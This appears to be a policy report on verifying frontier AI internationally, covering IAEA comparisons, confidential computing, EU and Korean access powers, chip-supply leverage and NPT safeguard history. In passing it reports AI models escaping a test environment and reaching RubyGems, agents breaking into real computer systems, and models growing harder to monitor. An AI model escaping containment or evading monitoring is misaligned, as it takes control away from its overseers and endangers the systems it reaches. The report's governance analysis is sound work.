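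Baker and colleagues think verification could ensure that governments understand the newest abilities before they spread, and have time to prepare defences. An inspectorate could do this by checking only large training runs, as long as the most capable models continue to need them. Baker and colleagues do not expect inspectors to keep a given ability out of reach forever.

### Does the nuclear comparison hold?

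Belfield argues that inspectors could monitor the training of a frontier model much as they monitor uranium enrichment, because training takes huge amounts of equipment and energy. Belfield expected the largest training runs to reach 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030, using tens of millions of H100 chips or their equivalent and about 5 gigawatts of power. Critics of an IAEA for AI often point out that software, unlike uranium, is easy to copy, but Belfield replies that this applies to a finished model and not to the process of training one.

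This is a good answer until the developer publishes the weights or somebody steals them, after which no inspector could recall the copies. Gomes reports that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that people can run smaller ones on ordinary computers.

The risks of AI are also in dispute, whereas Hiroshima had left little doubt about the dangers of nuclear weapons by the time governments founded the IAEA. Belfield sees "a remarkable degree of agreement" among the main states that frontier AI could threaten national security, and expects independent evaluations to supply evidence on what remains uncertain. The events of 2026 only partly support this view. Several developers disclosed serious incidents over the summer, but the United States still rejected global governance in September. Better evidence may reduce the scientific dispute without bringing governments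 closer to agreeing on what to do. A narrow rule would require less agreement. Two governments that disagree about whether AI could wipe out humanity may both want to hear quickly when an AI agent has broken into their computers.

Another common objection is that private companies lead in AI, while governments ran the early nuclear programmes. But nuclear inspectors today visit private plants and hold the government responsible for letting them in. Belfield argues that governments could also withhold advanced chips from any company that refused oversight. Some developers would welcome inspectors who checked their rivals. Fortune (2026) reported in July that AI laboratories wanted neutral, government-backed guidance to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules.

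Private ownership makes it harder to assign blame, because an inspector who finds a violation may not know whether the company acted alone or with its government's help. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments to report violations on their territory, so that failing to report one would count against them. Hatz describes proposals in which private auditors would examine a company's management and security under public supervision, while a public body would carry out the most important model tests.

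Some critics think the IAEA has failed, and point to its trouble with enforcement. Belfield answers that most assessments find it remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and detecting violations. Both views can be right, because the agency leaves heavy penalties to the Security Council. Ansari concludes from the IAEA's methods that monitoring equipment doesn't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves traces.

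The IAEA's failure in Iraq is a more serious warning for AI than its enforcement problems, because undeclared sites are the weak point of AI verification too. In an earlier study that Hatz reviews, Baker argued with cautious optimism that governments could reduce the difficulties to a level that nuclear inspectors have handled successfully, if they concentrated on chips and developed the methods in advance.

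### Can inspectors protect trade secrets?

Developers often most want to protect the information that would be most useful to an inspector. This includes the model's weights, its training methods and its training data, which may contain private information about users.

One solution is confidential computing, which lets an inspector test a model without seeing it and without showing the developer the test questions. The developer supplies the encrypted model and the inspector supplies the encrypted questions, after both have read the program that will run the test. The hardware runs only that program and releases a short result, perhaps just "pass" or "fail", with a digital signature showing which program produced it. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this method with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software.

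Inspectors and developers could also share control of a separate set of computers. The inspector would provide and operate the machines, while the developer would control the room around them and everything that left it. The developer could then bring in a complete model and its training records and be reasonably sure only the agreed result would get out. For sensors and network devices, both sides could agree on one simple public design and take random samples apart to look for hidden functions.

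These arrangements are promising, but current hardware may not withstand attacks by a determined government. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and related security functions. Trust is an even greater problem between the United States and China, because each would suspect chips and devices the other made. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, therefore discuss how the two countries could develop verification tools in ways that both would trust. They think practical arrangements will require further research and testing, with help from governments and industry.

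Better hardware would not remove every conflict between inspection and secrecy. If the developer can read the test questions, it can train the model to pass, but if it can't, it has to trust that the questions will not draw out more than the inspector needs to know. A fixed test with a one-word result reveals very little, but it can find only the problems its designers thought of. An expert who can question the model freely and follow up on strange answers will find more problems, but will also learn more about how the model works.

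The locations of chips are much less sensitive than information about how companies use them. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, despite the military risk. Governments that are not ready to open their laboratories could begin by exchanging lists of large data centres and letting inspectors confirm them.

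## Can middle powers obtain access to foreign models without an agency?

Some middle powers can already obtain access to foreign models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand access to a general-purpose model sold in the EU and fine a developer that refuses, wherever the developer is based. South Korea can demand documents and send officials into company offices, though its fines are tiny. Britain, Canada, Japan and Australia have passed no comparable law for frontier models. These legal powers all depend on the developer doing business in the jurisdiction, and they are weakest over models that a company keeps for its own use.

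### What Brussels can demand

The Commission acts through its AI Office and usually starts by asking developers for information. Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, it can request the documents they must keep and anything else it needs to judge whether they are complying. If the answers are insufficient, or if officials suspect a Europe-wide danger, *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission may request access through an API (the interface that software uses to query a model) or by other technical means, "including source code".

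In July, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) set out the details. The Commission may ask for the model's weights, for access to the computers that host the model, and for the ability to inspect and change the system's state while testing it. Access can include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". The Commission can make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators did, so that the company cannot study the test questions and train its next model to pass. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must look at any contracts the expert has had with any developer over at least the previous twelve months.

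This is far more specific than the "sufficient access" in the September call. The Commission decides how much access is enough and sets the deadline, but the request must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer for refusing access. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases, the July rules allow the Commission to keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there appears to be an infringement.

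Unlike EU competition law, none of these articles lets officials search a developer's offices. A company determined to keep evaluators out can still do so and pay the fine, but the access is compelled because refusing it breaks the law.

The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus package, but the consolidated text of 27 July shows no changes to the four articles above. According to the European Commission, developers have until August 2027 to bring models they put on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

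The Commission may find it harder to staff these powers than to defend them in court. The unit responsible for evaluations had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The staff can call on a panel of 60 outside scientists, who can also issue an alert that prompts an evaluation.

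### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after enforcement began. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of the most powerful models received extra questions about the risks they must manage.

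In October, Euronews reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's incidents (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). A government without a law like the EU's would have had only the documents the companies volunteered.

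By late November the Commission had asked both companies more questions. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

Companies may not report incidents even when the law requires it. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes this failure and the wider doubts about the Act.

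Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, reminded developers in September that Brussels could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Campaigners want the Commission to do more than ask questions. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to support evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They pointed out that the most demanding duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check those declarations, including how much computing power a developer used and how its model performed in tests. Such checks would be verification in the full sense, because the Act supplies the rule to check against.

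### What Seoul can demand

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea, so it can cover an American company that has no Korean office. A foreign company whose revenue or number of Korean users exceeds certain thresholds must appoint a local representative, who answers to the science ministry on its behalf. Without a representative, officials might have nobody in the country to serve with an order.

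The Act also requires developers of very large systems to identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to respond to accidents, and report the results to the ministry. The government set the computing threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure, and added other conditions, so these duties apply to few if any systems.

If the ministry suspects a breach of certain duties, including these, it can demand documents and send officials to inspect the company's premises and records. It can then order the company to stop or correct the breach. On paper, the right to enter offices goes beyond anything in the EU's Act, but it covers only offices in Korea, and the people and computers behind an American model are mostly elsewhere. The Korean Act also has nothing like the Commission's detailed list of weights, source code and employee-level access.

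Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, which is too small to matter to a frontier developer. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year and to reserve investigations for exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious violations of rights. Korea's main leverage is that it could issue a public order against a company that wants to keep its Korean customers.

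### Where the law stops short

Britain has no legal power designed for frontier models, and its AI Security Institute tests them by agreement. British regulators do have some legal powers over foreign companies. The communications regulator, Ofcom, can demand information from online services about illegal content and the protection of children, and the data protection regulator can investigate how a company handles personal data. The two regulators might learn something about a chatbot this way, but they could not order tests of whether an unreleased model can break into computer systems.

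Canada came closer than Britain to a comparable law. A bill introduced in 2022 would have let a minister demand records about high-impact AI systems and order an audit, but it lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. Canada has since proposed an international "Technology Stability Board" for AI, which the open letter to EU leaders endorses. The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, and if the new board works the same way, it will leave the legal powers to national regulators.

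Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 requires companies to cooperate with the government, which can investigate harmful cases and give advice, but the act sets no penalties. In December 2025, Australia's government chose to rely on existing laws instead of the mandatory AI safeguards it had been considering. Existing laws can have some force. In October 2025, Australia's online safety regulator used legal notices to make four providers of AI companions explain how they protect children, but this power is limited to one kind of harm.

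### A model that never leaves the company

Suppose an American developer trains its most powerful model in Texas and never sells it, but its engineers use it to write code and run experiments. This is close to the situation that worries many safety researchers most. It is also the case in which other countries' powers to obtain access are least certain.

The argument in Brussels is about whether the Act covers a model before anyone sells it. The Commission told Soares that developers' duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run until its retirement. According to PPC Land, developers must also notify the Commission within two weeks when a model reaches 10²⁵ operations or when they expect it to. On this reading, the Commission should learn about a very large model while it is still in training.

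*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), which sets out the legal arguments on both sides, identifies two exemptions that critics of that reading cite. Article 2(6) covers models developed and used solely for scientific research, and Article 2(8) covers research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel told Soares that the AI Act is "product legislation", built around the moment a product goes on sale. Such a law is a poor fit for a model that is never sold.

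The Act's explanatory text can support either side. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems* reproduces a passage that exempts a company's own model if the company uses it for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But under the next sentence, models posing systemic risks should always be subject to the relevant duties, and the sentence after that excludes models used before release solely for research, development and prototyping.

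The developer in Texas would rely on the last sentence. The Commission could reply that a model which has written much of the company's code for months is a working tool, whatever the company calls it, and that the code may end up in products sold in Europe. That argument is reasonable, but recitals only guide how a law is interpreted, and no court has settled the point. The Commission's case is stronger if the developer intends to sell the model in the EU later. If it never will, the lifecycle argument is much weaker, because the model may never become a product.

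South Korea would have a harder time getting access because the Korean Act defines an AI developer as someone who develops AI and provides it to others, and the Texas company doesn't provide this model to anyone. The UK could only ask the company for access.

The answers change if the company sells something else in the country or if the model causes harm there.

| Situation | Brussels | Seoul | London |
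|---|---|---|---|
| The company sells nothing locally and keeps the model in the United States | No practical power | No power | Can ask for voluntary access |
| It sells an older model locally | Can demand information about the older model and access to it; reach over the internal one is disputed | Can investigate the older model if the Act's duties apply to it | Can ask; other regulators can act on content or personal data |
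| It plans to sell the internal model locally | Claims that duties apply from the start of training | Duties begin when the company provides the model | Can ask |
| The internal model breaks into a local computer system | Can demand information, as it did after the summer's incidents, but the legal basis is contested | Could argue that the incident affected Korean users | Police can investigate, but evidence in the United States may require American help |

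The second row covers most of the leading developers, because they all want European customers. The Commission can question these companies and fine them based on their large turnover. But its heaviest sanction, withdrawing a model from the market, achieves nothing if the model isn't sold there. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a company could also get round the Act by saying that it had shut down the offending model and was now using a different one.

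Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the EU's AI Act, believes the Commission has the powers it needs but lacks political backing, staff and expertise. He may be right about models on the EU market. For models that developers keep for internal use, a short amendment stating that the Act's duties cover such models at any developer that sells in the EU would help more than additional staff. Developers would object that the EU was regulating American research, and the objection would have some merit.

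### Customers, landlords and suppliers

The AI Act works because developers want to sell in Europe. Other middle powers could use their markets the same way, either alone or by adopting similar rules together. A group could do this without an agency. Each member could require developers to give evaluators access to their models as a condition of sale, and could accept the results of other members' evaluations. The EU's current rules are not designed for sharing these results, because they protect business secrets and bind the Commission's experts to confidentiality. Countries outside the EU would mostly see the consequences of an evaluation, such as a recall, without the evidence behind it.

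A country that hosts data centres has a claim to access even if the model isn't sold there. If the Texas company ran its internal model on computers in Norway, the Norwegian parliament could require the operator to report large jobs and admit inspectors. Belfield proposes something similar for the United States, where auditors would receive regular anonymised reports on how the largest data centres were being used. In one version, auditors would also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that failed to respond in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. In 2025 OpenAI announced plans for large data centres in Norway and the United Arab Emirates. Both countries later signed the September call. But neither could make a company keep its most sensitive work there, and a developer that dislikes the terms can move its model to another country much more easily than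 a utility can move a reactor.

The chip supply chain gives a few middle powers influence even over developers that have no sales or computing on their territory. Belfield notes that each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. The chain depends on the Dutch company ASML, the Korean memory makers and several Japanese companies. The Japanese companies supply much of the light-sensitive chemical used to print circuits, along with specialised machines that other manufacturers would struggle to replace.

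The most developed proposal to exchange chips for inspection is Belfield's plan, which would reserve advanced chips for countries that an international agency has certified. In a version without an agency, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would make inspection a condition of their own export licences. The Dutch and Japanese governments already license exports of some chip-making machines, under controls they tightened in 2023 after American pressure to keep the machines from China. They would use the same licensing powers to seek access to American laboratories.

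Attaching conditions to chip supplies would be a clumsy way to obtain access. ASML sells machines to chip manufacturers such as TSMC, which make processors for designers such as NVIDIA. The designers then sell the processors to the companies that train models. A Dutch condition on ASML's sales would have to pass through three sets of contracts before it reached OpenAI, and Taiwan would suffer first if it failed. South Korea could act faster because its memory chips are closer to the finished product. But neither country could do much about the millions of chips already installed, and a developer could train dangerous models on those for years.

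### The price of using leverage

The United States could retaliate against each of these countries. ASML's most advanced machines use a light source made in California, so Washington could stop the Dutch from shipping them to anyone. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on American chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. In a trade deal that November, South Korea promised not to discriminate against American companies in its digital laws. An inspection rule that applied equally to Korean developers would arguably be consistent with that promise, but Seoul would have to persuade an administration that objects to foreign oversight in general.

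Suppliers also lose customers when they withhold a machine or material to put pressure on a buyer, so the threat is most effective when they do not have to carry it out. When Japan restricted exports of three chip-making materials to South Korea in 2019, South Korea complained to the World Trade Organization and spent heavily on developing its own suppliers. Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023.

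Developers can also retaliate by withholding their products. In 2024 Meta decided not to offer the EU an AI model that handles images as well as text, citing unpredictable regulation. The US government can cut off foreign users too, as it did in June 2026 when it barred them from Anthropic's newest models.

A developer's threat to withdraw is more credible against Norway or Singapore than against a market as large as the EU's. If a company did leave the EU, the Commission would lose its main basis for future demands. It could still fine the company for earlier breaches, usually within five years, but would find it much harder to examine anything new. Governments therefore have good reason to begin with modest demands, such as incident logs and supervised tests, which matter less to a company than keeping its European customers, and to leave recalls and export bans as last resorts.

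### Would Washington share what it finds?

Bills introduced in the US Congress in 2026 would place government evaluators inside AI companies. This would solve the jurisdiction problem for the model in Texas, since it is on American soil whether or not anyone sells it. But the evaluators would work for the US government, and a middle power would learn only what the US government chose to share.

American officials would have reasons to withhold information. A report on a model's ability to attack computer networks might reveal weaknesses that intelligence agencies wanted to keep secret, and companies would object to their research reaching foreign governments. Britain would probably learn more than most countries, because its institute and its American counterpart tested unreleased models together in 2024, with the developers' consent. Canada and Australia have close intelligence ties with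 Washington. Kenya or Brazil could expect much less information, and might depend on Britain or the EU to relay a warning.

Allies could ask for a clause in the legislation that allows evaluators to share results with trusted foreign institutes and requires them to warn any country whose systems a model has attacked. The warning requirement matters more to countries without a trusted institute. The European Commission could also use Article 91 to request the developer's copy of an American evaluation if it needed the results to judge compliance. The developer might then have to break either European law or an American secrecy rule, so the EU and the United States would do better to agree on terms beforehand.

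American politics may be moving in the allies' favour. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because voters were worried about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, saw working with Congress as a chance to discuss global governance of AI, though she expected it to take time. A law that sends inspectors into American laboratories would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and American legislators have little reason to make a difficult bill harder to pass by sharing the inspectors' findings with foreigners.

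## Why did middle powers leave verification and compelled access out for so long?

Governments rarely explain what they leave out of a text. Støre and Stubb have given the fullest official accounts, but they explained why they acted in September 2026, not why they and others had asked for so little since 2023. Explanations of the earlier silence are therefore largely inference. They can still be tested, because each implies which governments would keep quiet and what would have to change before they spoke up.

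### Dependence on the United States

Many middle powers rely on American companies for AI models and on American forces for defence, so they may avoid asking for anything that Washington would resent. AMC Insights (2026), published at Uppsala University, describes a dilemma for mid-sized economies. Adopting foreign frontier AI makes them vulnerable to whichever state controls it, since that state could restrict the service or keep the best capabilities for itself. But if they limit their use of it, they risk falling irreversibly behind, economically and militarily.

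Dependence on the United States was probably not the main cause. If it had been, America's closest allies would have been the quietest, and they would have spoken more freely under Joe Biden than under Donald Trump. Some close allies did hold back from the September call. Britain, which was trying to reassure Trump's officials about technology policy, did not sign, and neither did Japan or South Korea at its launch, though both host American troops. But 12 of the 20 countries that launched the call, Australia and eleven members of NATO, have a defence treaty with the United States. They signed a year after Trump's government had told the Security Council that it rejected any centralized international control of AI. Under Biden, whose government helped to found the network of AI security institutes and brought AI to the Security Council, America's allies still did not ask for verification.

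Judging by the wording of their requests, middle powers' dependence on American AI probably limited how much they asked for, since a request to "explore creating" an institution is easier to defend in Washington than a demand to inspect OpenAI. Dependence can also be a reason to ask for inspection, because a country that runs its hospitals on a foreign model has more need to know whether the model is safe. Yet when the United States cut off foreign users of Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, G7 leaders were worried about supply rather than inspection, and discussed how trusted partners could get access.

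AMC Insights also describes a plan for mid-sized economies to pool their computing power, energy, talent and data to build competitive models. A government that prefers this plan has another reason to say little about inspectors, because they would want to inspect the models it hopes to own.

### Writing rules with the countries to be inspected

When the United States or China helps write a text, it can block any clause that would open its companies to inspectors. This would explain why governments agreed on their strongest language about outside testing in groups that did not include China.

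The two texts of autumn 2026 are better evidence. Six governments backed both texts, but in the November Paris declaration, which nine companies also signed, they accepted much weaker wording on a new institution than in the other text. That fits the explanation, though it does not prove that the companies asked for the change.

The need for consensus does not fully explain why middle powers left verification and compelled access out. The United States did not sign the Paris statement of February 2025, but the text was no stronger as a result. In Geneva in July 2026, governments could speak without anyone's agreement, yet none of those in the safety session asked for international inspectors. Middle powers could also have written their own text at any time, as Norway and Finland did in about a week.

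European governments did not object to compelled access in principle. On 21 May 2024, EU ministers gave final approval to the AI Act, which lets the Commission demand access to models. On the same day, leaders at the Seoul summit, including the EU's, issued a declaration that gave nobody such a right. The EU could pass its own law without American or Chinese agreement. The contrast suggests that many governments saw compelled access as a matter for domestic law and left it out of international texts because they saw no prospect of agreement there.

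### Protecting companies at home

A government may also keep quiet about inspection to protect its own developers. If so, countries with ambitious AI companies would be more reluctant to mention it than countries without any.

Some governments did seem to protect their own developers inside the EU. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued that the AI Act should govern developers of general-purpose models through codes of conduct instead of binding rules. But the pattern does not hold internationally. Companies from four middle powers, France, Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, made safety promises in Seoul. Of these countries, Canada and the Emirates signed the September call at its launch, and France joined two days later. Costa Rica, which has no frontier developer to protect, wanted countries to recognise each other's audits but did not ask for inspectors either.

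### What West Germany and Japan feared

Industrial secrecy mattered much more in the 1960s, when inspectors would be visiting the middle powers' own plants.

Safeguards began as a condition for sharing technology. *Nuclear Safeguards* (Fischer, 2007) recounts that in November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada offered to exchange basic scientific literature on atomic energy, but only once acceptable safeguards were possible. According to a US State Department history, from December 1965 the West German chancellor, Ludwig Erhard, and other European leaders worried about the American lead in money and technical resources, and feared permanent second-class status in new fields, including computer science and atomic energy. A committee chaired by President Lyndon Johnson's science adviser concluded in January 1967 that the problem was mainly political.

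The draft NPT threatened to widen the gap, because inspectors would enter nuclear plants in West Germany and Japan but not those of their American competitors. Von Baeckmann's *IAEA safeguards in nuclear-weapon States* records the complaints of several industrialised countries without nuclear weapons. They expected safeguards to cost their industries money and increase the risk of industrial espionage, and they feared for the confidentiality of their contracts.

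West Germany also had a concern as a member of Euratom, the European atomic energy community, which already ran its own inspections. In August 1967 American negotiators held that the treaty had to let Euratom's safeguards continue and allow a transition period, according to a State Department record of their talks with the Soviet Union.

Some governments resisted the treaty for reasons that had little to do with inspection. The official history by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, ACDA (2025), has a chapter on "Problem Countries", including Australia, Brazil, India, Israel, Italy, Japan and West Germany. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* reports that Indira Gandhi wanted to keep India's option to build nuclear weapons, with China and Pakistan as neighbours. Brazil objected on grounds of sovereignty and wanted to develop nuclear explosives for peaceful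 uses, which the treaty prohibited. Pakistan would not support the treaty without India, and Argentina and Chile would not sign without Brazil.

### The offers of 1967 and the talks of 1970–71

Johnson answered the complaint about unequal treatment on 2 December 1967, saying the United States was "not asking any country to accept safeguards that we are unwilling to accept ourselves". He offered to let the IAEA inspect all American nuclear activities except those with direct national security significance, once safeguards applied under the treaty. Britain made a similar offer two days later.

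The details of inspection were not yet settled when the NPT took effect in March 1970. The IAEA's Board set up a committee that April to write a template for the new safeguards agreements. It met from June 1970 to March 1971, with 40 to 50 countries usually present. Ungerer (1971), in *Safeguards*, gives the view of West Germany's representative in Vienna, alongside accounts by Japanese, Soviet, British and American participants.

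Werner Ungerer recalled that countries with no significant nuclear industry wanted a quick agreement and would have been content with the existing inspection rules. Countries with large industries had signed the treaty but made ratification depend on satisfactory safeguards. This gave West Germany and Japan bargaining power, because the United States and the Soviet Union wanted them in the treaty.

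The resulting template answered most of their complaints.

| Concern | What the 1971 template provided |
|---|---|
| Inspectors could learn secrets by walking around a plant | Routine access normally limited to agreed "strategic points" |
| Inspectors could come too often | Maximum inspection effort for each of three classes of facility |
| The agency could collect or leak commercial information | Only the minimum information necessary, and a duty to keep it secret |
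| A state might distrust a particular inspector | The state has to agree to each inspector's appointment |
| International checks could duplicate national or Euratom checks | The agency verifies the findings of those systems instead of replacing them |
| Poorer countries could face rising costs | Their contributions to safeguards held at about the 1971 level |

The template allowed more inspection at more dangerous facilities. A small research reactor might get one inspection a year, while inspectors could be present continuously at a large plant that separated plutonium.

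Ryukichi Imai, of the Japan Atomic Power Company, argued that nuclear safeguards should not be "Big Brother's watch over everybody's shoulder". Inspectors only had to make detection likely enough to deter violations, without necessarily catching a state in the act. Imai thought that statistics on the flow of nuclear material could provide much of that deterrence, and that occasional visits by people might not be the most reliable source of evidence.

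The American participant, Myron Kratzer, emphasised that the inspectors had kept the right to check data from national accounting systems independently. The agency would use those systems as far as possible, but it could not judge that nobody had diverted material based only on information from the party under inspection.

Imai also admitted that delegates had sometimes agreed to a clause without understanding it the same way. They left much of the detail to later arrangements. The September signatories' vagueness about verification therefore has a precedent, but the 1971 delegates already had a treaty that set out what inspectors were supposed to check.

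The compromise weakened the system. *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years* (1997) recounts that after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, people questioned whether safeguards would have detected military use of the reactor in time. The later discovery of undeclared sites in Iraq made these doubts much stronger.

### Did the offers make inspection equal?

Ungerer thought the template had largely dispelled the fear of discrimination. He wrote that the fear would disappear entirely only when inspections also adequately covered civilian nuclear material in the nuclear-weapon states.

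Britain's safeguards agreement with the IAEA came into force in August 1978 and the American one in December 1980, more than a decade after the two countries had offered to accept inspections. Early discussions suggested that the agency should spend between a fifth and a third of the effort needed to inspect the nuclear powers' civilian industries fully. Von Baeckmann, an adviser in the agency's safeguards department, reported that it had never reached even that level. In 1986 inspectors visited nine facilities in the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union and spent about 900 man-days there, compared with 7,400 in countries without nuclear weapons.

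*LBJ's Safeguards Legacy* (Hibbs, 2013) attributes the limited inspection of the nuclear powers mainly to money. The agency would usually learn very little from inspecting another reactor in a country that already had the bomb. In 1996 an American laboratory estimated that covering all nuclear materials in the five recognised nuclear powers, India, Pakistan and Israel would take 35,000 days of inspection a year, compared with the 8,200 that the agency's whole system then required. Some members were still asking for wider inspection of the nuclear powers in 2013.

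The offers worked much better as diplomacy. Von Baeckmann had no doubt that they helped other states to accept safeguards, and pointed to the declaration West Germany made when it signed the NPT. West Germany ratified the treaty in 1975 and Japan in 1976, before either offer had become a working agreement. A promise to share the burden, together with limits on what inspectors could do, was enough to persuade them.

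In AI, by contrast, American and Chinese companies have most of the secrets, so fear of industrial espionage should make the American and Chinese governments reluctant and leave middle powers free to demand inspection. Middle powers did not demand it, which is evidence against secrecy as the main reason. West Germany and Japan were also arguing about the terms of a draft treaty, whereas middle powers have no terms to accept or reject until somebody proposes a specific AI inspectorate.

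### Unequal rules and access to AI

Many developing countries worry more about missing out on AI than about inspecting it. If this were the main reason middle powers left out verification and compelled access, developing countries would ask for tools and training even when neither the United States nor China had any influence over the text, and richer countries would be the first to mention verification.

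This explanation fits the evidence better than most. Governments put capacity-building first in the consultations before Geneva, and the September call's original signatories were mostly European, with none from Latin America or South Asia. India and Brazil, both "problem countries" in 1968, have again emphasised sovereignty and fair access. Hatz found the same concern in research on AI, that plans relying on a club of technologically advanced states may deepen global inequality. People also make this criticism of the nuclear system. Hibbs noted that most states without nuclear weapons cared more about disarmament than about unequal inspection. Developing countries may likewise care more about being able to afford OpenAI's models than about who inspects the company.

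Kenya, South Africa and Pakistan are exceptions. The first two signed the call, and Pakistan complained in Geneva that developing countries could not verify assurances of safety for themselves. These governments apparently saw verification and development as compatible. The call's text made that easier, since its signatories wanted stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI".

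Rich middle powers also want access to AI models. In the text published by the Dutch government, the signatories of the November Paris declaration open by saying their ambition is "to lay the necessary foundations for safe adoption", which presents safety partly as a way to increase the use of AI. A government with that aim has reason to avoid a confrontation that might delay the next model.

### No rule to check, and doubts about checking

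The lack of rules for an inspector to check made verification harder to design, but it did not prevent governments from asking for it. Until May 2024 there were hardly any such rules. Companies then promised in Seoul to set risk thresholds and respect them, but governments did not start to discuss verification. In Seoul and Paris they only took note of the companies' promises. In September 2026 governments endorsed verification even though there was still no international rule, and they asked for an institution that could also set standards.

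Governments had a good reason to be careful about writing a treaty. Rules on AI often use a substitute for the danger itself, such as the amount of computing power. Such rules can become useless or even harmful when technology changes, according to an article summarised alongside the Institute for Law & AI's *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* Its examples of risky substitutes include "frontier AI" and "compute thresholds", both terms a treaty would most likely use.

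Doubts about whether verification works would also have discouraged governments, especially in 2023, when Guterres and Jack Clark both described the difficulties to the Security Council. If this explanation is right, governments should have become bolder as verification methods improved.

By mid-2025, middle powers had serious advice on verification to draw on. On 13 June, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI Models* (2025) argued that trusted, confidential ways to check claims about AI could help prevent an arms race. The full brief, the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), called computing power one of the most promising things to verify. A month later, 27 researchers published a large study, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025). Yet in August the General Assembly set the terms for its scientific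 panel and Global Dialogue without giving either the task of verification.

The Assembly had probably settled most of its text by the time the brief appeared, so the comparison is not quite fair. But governments had another year before Geneva. The methods a strict treaty would need most were still immature in September 2026, and governments endorsed verification anyway. Technical doubt therefore does not explain why they had avoided the subject, though it may explain why they did not specify a method.

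### Institutes that depend on companies' goodwill

Britain's AI Security Institute can examine models before release, which few other governments can do, but only if the developers agree. A government with this kind of access might worry that developers would become less open if it called for compulsory inspection. It might also believe that its institute made an inspectorate unnecessary. If these explanations are right, countries with institutes should have called for compulsory inspection less often than other countries, and even less often after the first institutes opened in late 2023.

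Five of the ten founding members of the network of institutes backed the September call at its launch, if the Commission president's support counts as the EU's. France followed two days later. Having an institute therefore did not prevent a government from endorsing verification.

The quality of an institute's access may matter more than whether the institute exists. Britain probably has the most access to lose, and it promoted standards and independent experts instead of verification and compelled access. But one country is weak evidence, especially because Britain also wanted to protect its relations with Washington and its plans for the G20.

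Third Way's *Check Before Launch* notes that vetting of models is voluntary in the United States as well, and that the government's testing centre has a budget of $15 million, too small to assess them systematically. Most governments used the institutes as a substitute for compelled access, but could have given them more power. The campaign group ControlAI, for example, proposed turning them into independent regulators that could enforce safety standards.

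### What changed in September 2026

Most of the conditions that might explain the silence were still there when Norway and Finland launched their call.

| Condition | Before summer 2026 | By 21 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American opposition to international control | Firm | Just as firm |
| International rule for an inspector to check | None | None |
| Methods for verifying large-scale AI work | Some ready, many immature | Little different |
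| Testing by national institutes | By consent | Still by consent, though the EU could now compel access |
| Incidents | Warnings about what models might do | Several developers had disclosed attacks on real systems |
| Company leaders | Warnings mostly about future systems | Calls to slow development at their own companies |
| Authors of the text | Usually a group that included the United States or China | A group that included neither |

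At the Geneva meeting on 7 July, Latvia and the United Arab Emirates asked for commitments that others could verify, but neither proposed an institution. Australia wanted to build on existing work. Eleven weeks later all three signed the call, which called for exploring an institution able to "enable verification". Neither American policy nor inspection technology had changed enough in that time to explain the shift.

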